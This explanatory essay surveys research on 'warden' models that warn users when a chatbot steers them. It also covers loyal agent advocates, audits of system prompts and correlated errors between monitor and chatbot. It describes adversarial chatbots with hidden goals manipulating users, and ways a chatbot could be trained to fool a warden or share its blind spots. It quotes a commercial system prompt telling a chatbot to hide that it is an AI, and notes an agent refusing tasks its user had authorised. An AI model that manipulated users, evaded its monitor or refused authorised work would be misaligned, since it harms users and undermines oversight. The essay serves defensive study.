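A user can usually show her conversation with an AI to anyone, even if the company won't let outsiders read its model's internal activity. A warden is an AI model that reads the conversation as it happens and sends her a private note if the AI she is talking to seems to be manipulating her. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The warden in the study couldn't see the other AI's private reasoning, speak to it or block its messages, and users could ignore the notes.

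### Four decisions with and without a warden

Each of 120 participants made four decisions while chatting with an AI. In two, picked at random, the AI was an adversary with a hidden goal, and in the other two it was an honest assistant. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions, and the rest had none. The adversary was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model.

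Participants without a warden made the choice the adversary wanted 65.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for those with one. Some people in both groups would have made that choice anyway, so both figures overstate how often the steering worked.

| Decision | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success with a warden | What the warden did when the AI was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of three funds to invest in | A fund with a high broker fee | 45 points | Made some users too cautious about risk |
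| Which files a coding assistant may open | The user's whole home folder | 39 points | Led users to offer narrower access |
| Which plan to present to a board | A bold plan with a probably worse payoff | 38 points | Moved users towards the better plan |
| Which of two candidates to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points, not statistically significant | Mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |

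The warden did best where it had something definite to check. Anyone can calculate a fund's expected return, and an assistant building a simple website doesn't need a person's whole home folder. Comparing two candidates takes more judgement, so honest advice is harder to tell from steering. The hiring result is also uncertain because only about 30 people in each group faced the adversary. An experiment that small would miss a true fall of 19 points more often than not.

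### The cost of false alarms

When the AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. So whether a warden does more good than harm depends on how often the AI has a hidden goal. If that happens in a share h of conversations, and all mistakes cost the same, the warden is worth having when

35.0h > 8.6(1 − h)

This requires h to be above about 20%, which seems very unlikely for most chatbots. But being steered into a bad investment may cost much more than being talked out of a slightly better one. If it costs ten times as much, a warden is worth having once h is above 2.4%. Some of the 8.6 points also represent little harm, since a user who shares one file instead of a folder can still get her website built.

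Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations, covering 14 decisions, in which another AI model played the user. A warden cut the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it also reduced good outcomes with honest assistants by 14.8 percentage points. On these figures, h would have to be above about 40% for the warden to do more good than harm, again assuming all mistakes are equally bad.

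The simulations also tested wardens of different strengths against an adversary that was the strongest model from the same family. The adversary succeeded 13.5% of the time against the weakest warden and 10.8% against a warden as capable as itself. A weak warden may be enough because it only has to notice that something is wrong and get the user to look again, which it can do without knowing the right answer.

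These figures are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting how well they would protect people, because the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than the human participants did. Telling a simulated user to be sceptical, without a warden, worked about as well as some of the wardens.

### Longer conversations and harder adversaries

The human participants' chats lasted only 9 to 11 turns. Over months of use, a chatbot could change someone's mind gradually without any one conversation looking suspicious. The adversary was also an off-the-shelf model, not trained to get past a warden. Debaters trained against an AI judge have learned to exploit its mistakes, and a chatbot trained against a popular warden might do the same.

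Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average. The researchers had not yet told them which AIs had hidden goals, so they had little way of knowing whether its warnings were right. A user who trusts her warden this much may also assume the advice is good when the warden gives no warning.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an AI that sometimes steered them. Warnings that users could dismiss cut the share of steered recommendations they followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. The share was 63.0% when users had to write a reply to each warning and about 60% when they got lessons about manipulation beforehand, but neither result differed significantly from having no help.

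The warnings worked even though users seemed no more aware of the steering. Across the experiment, 80% of people never flagged a manipulative message, so a warden's supplier can't find out how well it works just by asking users whether they noticed manipulation. The monitor also gave more than three false alarms for every message it missed, and people tend to ignore warnings that are often wrong.

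Warnings might work better if they told users what the AI was trying to achieve. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, an experiment with 488 people. Those who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards the belief the AI was promoting. But the warnings were based on the AI's own plan, which a real warden wouldn't see. Two human readers who tried to identify the AI's tactics from the text alone agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. The experiment also had no honest assistant, so it can't show how often such warnings would put people off good advice.

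A simple label may give users some of the same protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were less persuaded by a chatbot after reading that it intended to persuade them. A label costs much less than a warden, but a company with something to hide is unlikely to add one unless the law requires it.

### Who supplies the warden

The company that runs the chatbot could easily supply a warden too, but like a captured auditor, that warden might not object when the chatbot steers users in ways that earn the company money.

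An independent warden would avoid that conflict, but its supplier might see everything the user typed, including things she would normally tell only a doctor or lawyer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a model that anyone can download, so that later versions might run on the user's own computer. This looks practical, because one of the two wardens that best balanced catching adversaries with leaving honest assistants alone in the simulations was Gemma 3 4B, a very small model.

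Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want users to have their own AI do far more than warn them. They expect AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, to handle most of what people now do online. By default, large technology companies will probably control these agents and design them to serve the companies' interests. The paper calls these platform agents. A platform agent could learn a great deal about a user, favour its owner's products and make it hard to switch to a competitor. An agent advocate would act only for the user, as a lawyer should for a client, and could run on the user's own device or in a private cloud.

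Kapoor and colleagues think agent advocates need three kinds of support. Governments should help pay for capable open models and the computing power to run them, since a company that supplies a closed model can change its terms. Agents also need common technical standards, with credentials that identify who is responsible for each agent. And competition regulators should stop platforms from blocking agents that might take their business.

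They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an AI agent's loyalty, and that people may prefer a platform's agent for its convenience. A company that sells agent advocates may later be tempted to turn them into platform agents. Open models and easy switching would help users leave such a company, but only if they noticed the change. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual remedies for a disloyal agent, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well when an AI makes very fast decisions that nobody can interpret.

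### Promises of loyalty

AI companies could promise in their contracts to be loyal to users, but the largest ones don't. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveys the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and finds no duty of loyalty to the user in any of them. Paying for a subscription generally doesn't change this. Suppliers of legal software often accept limited duties to law firms, partly because the firms need to keep their clients' communications privileged. Consumer AI companies could presumably do the same if enough customers insisted.

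Greenwood also built a test of 47 situations for an AI agent that has a written contract to serve its user. A small OpenAI model passed 33 of the 40 consumer situations and all seven business ones. Its failures included refusing tasks that the user had authorised. The test is much weaker evidence about divided loyalties, because only three situations checked for conflicts of interest. The model passed all three, but a model that gave in to such conflicts 30% of the time would still pass all three about a third of the time.

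The test is part of a joint project by Stanford University and Consumer Reports, a magazine publisher and testing organisation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes plans for a neutral service that would rate agents on their performance and on the duties they accept. Consumer Reports already acts for consumers through Permission Slip, an authorised agent service. Consumer Reports' standard for AI financial products requires them to make the customer's financial interests their primary objective.

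It is unclear who would certify loyal agents and who would pay. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* mentions Consumer Reports itself, a new professional association, and a movement modelled on the certification of socially responsible companies. According to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*, people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Visa came to one of the project's workshops. Their help may make the standards practical, but companies that help write a standard have an interest in one their products can pass.

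In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) want the law to impose the duty, starting with areas such as finance and healthcare. The duty would fall on the companies that develop and run agents, because software has no money to pay damages. Disclosing a conflict of interest wouldn't be enough, since a user may never see the cheaper hotel that her agent passed over. She would also be unlikely to sue, so they want regulators involved as well as courts. A draft bill by Senator Mark Warner, the AI AGENT Act, would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and ban agents from benefiting the provider at the user's expense.

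### Reading a chatbot's hidden instructions

An auditor could look for disloyalty in the system prompt, the instructions a company gives its chatbot before the user types anything. The user normally can't see these instructions. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the system prompts of 88 commercial products for instructions that protect users or work against them. An AI model picked out candidates, trained annotators checked them, and three experts labelled an instruction as harmful only if they all agreed.

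Every product except one had at least one protective instruction, but 34 of them (39%) also had at least one that worked against users. One prompt told the chatbot: "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Another told it to use people's personal information in its answers without saying so. Harmful instructions became less common during 2025, appearing in 67% of the products from the first quarter and 29% of those from the last.

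The prompts came from public collections of leaked or published ones, so they may not be typical, and companies may have changed them since. Anthropic's products got the best results, but Anthropic's Claude picked out the candidates. Human reviewers could reject its suggestions and add things it had missed, and Anthropic's prompts may well be better. Still, having another company's model pick out the candidates again would be a useful check.

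Lin and colleagues suggest that developers show their prompts to independent auditors in confidence before releasing a product, and that developers with good prompts receive a public certificate. A warden can't easily detect that a chatbot has been instructed to favour a certain brand, because the chatbot might seem reasonable in any one conversation, but an auditor could read the instruction. The auditor would also have to test the product, because a company can train a preference into a model without mentioning it in the prompt.

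### When everyone has an agent

Even perfectly loyal agents can leave their users worse off as a group. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied people who had to share something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. They compared one agent that served everybody with a team in which each person had an agent and the agents could message each other. The single agent got better results in all four settings they tested. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them:

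| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers trying to add code before a deadline (share of the best possible value) | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic, with details spread over several calls (share of cases handled successfully) | 85% | 70% |

In the fourth setting, groups shared a food order or a booking, and one person made a particular request. The single agent fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did. An agent in a team often completed the order before reading the message containing the request.

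Inactivity was another problem in larger teams. When researchers shared a computing budget, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen for one OpenAI model. At the clinic, agents often had all the facts they needed and still didn't book the urgent patient.

Better rules fixed much of this. Instructing the clinic's agents to book urgent patients for the same day and act on what they heard from other callers raised Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic cases from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent succeeded in 84.3% of cases without those instructions. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages turned 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts into successes, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. But setting such rules requires someone to be in charge of the shared system.

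These results don't refute the case for agent advocates, because the single agent in the experiments was trying to serve everyone. Kapoor and colleagues worry that a platform's agent wouldn't. With the computing budget, a platform could keep half of the value its agent produced and still leave users slightly better off as a group than separate agents did. With the programmers' deadline, it could keep only about 12%. One person can also lose even when the group gains overall, and someone whose request the single agent drops may have nobody to argue for her. A warden might help, since it could watch the shared agent for her without competing for the budget or the appointment.

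Another difficulty is that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine identical agents had eight jobs to complete. Groups using a model called Sol completed six on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent received a different number, which gave them a way to choose differently.

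### Mistakes the warden shares

A warden built on the same model as the chatbot may make the same mistakes. This matters less when the chatbot has a hidden goal, because the warden then has to detect manipulation rather than unintended errors. In the experiment with 120 people, the warden helped even though both models came from Google. But the tenant who took nine claims to the housing clinic may have used a chatbot with no hidden goal. A warden looking for manipulation might have found nothing to report, and one that checked the law might have accepted the same bad claims.

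Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often this happens. Suppose the chatbot wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the warden wrongly accepts a share p₂. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. If each model accepts 30% of false claims and ρ is 0, both accept 9% of them. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that, on one measure of internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If errors were correlated to the same degree, both models would accept about 17% of false claims in the first case and 14% in the second. Halving the warden's error rate would lower the same-family figure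 to about 10%.

So it may be better to choose a warden for its accuracy than for coming from a different company. In the actual tests, changing families made little difference. On the same measure, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. On another measure, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If the chatbot's and the warden's error rates both fell from 30% to 10% while the correlation between their errors rose from 0.36 to 0.6, they would both be wrong about 6% of false claims instead of 17%. The user would be safer overall, but the warden would miss 64% of the chatbot's remaining mistakes, up from 55%.

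Some evidence makes the overlap between models' faults look larger than it is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. But when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so we would expect a high correlation even if the models shared no faults.

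Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. An auditor could ask the chatbot and the warden whether a tenant's claim is still within the time limit, and separately whether the time limit has passed. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share a mistake. But if both say yes to the first and no to the second, their answers are consistent and may still be wrong. A model trained to be consistent will make most of its mistakes this way, and only someone who knows the time limit will notice them.
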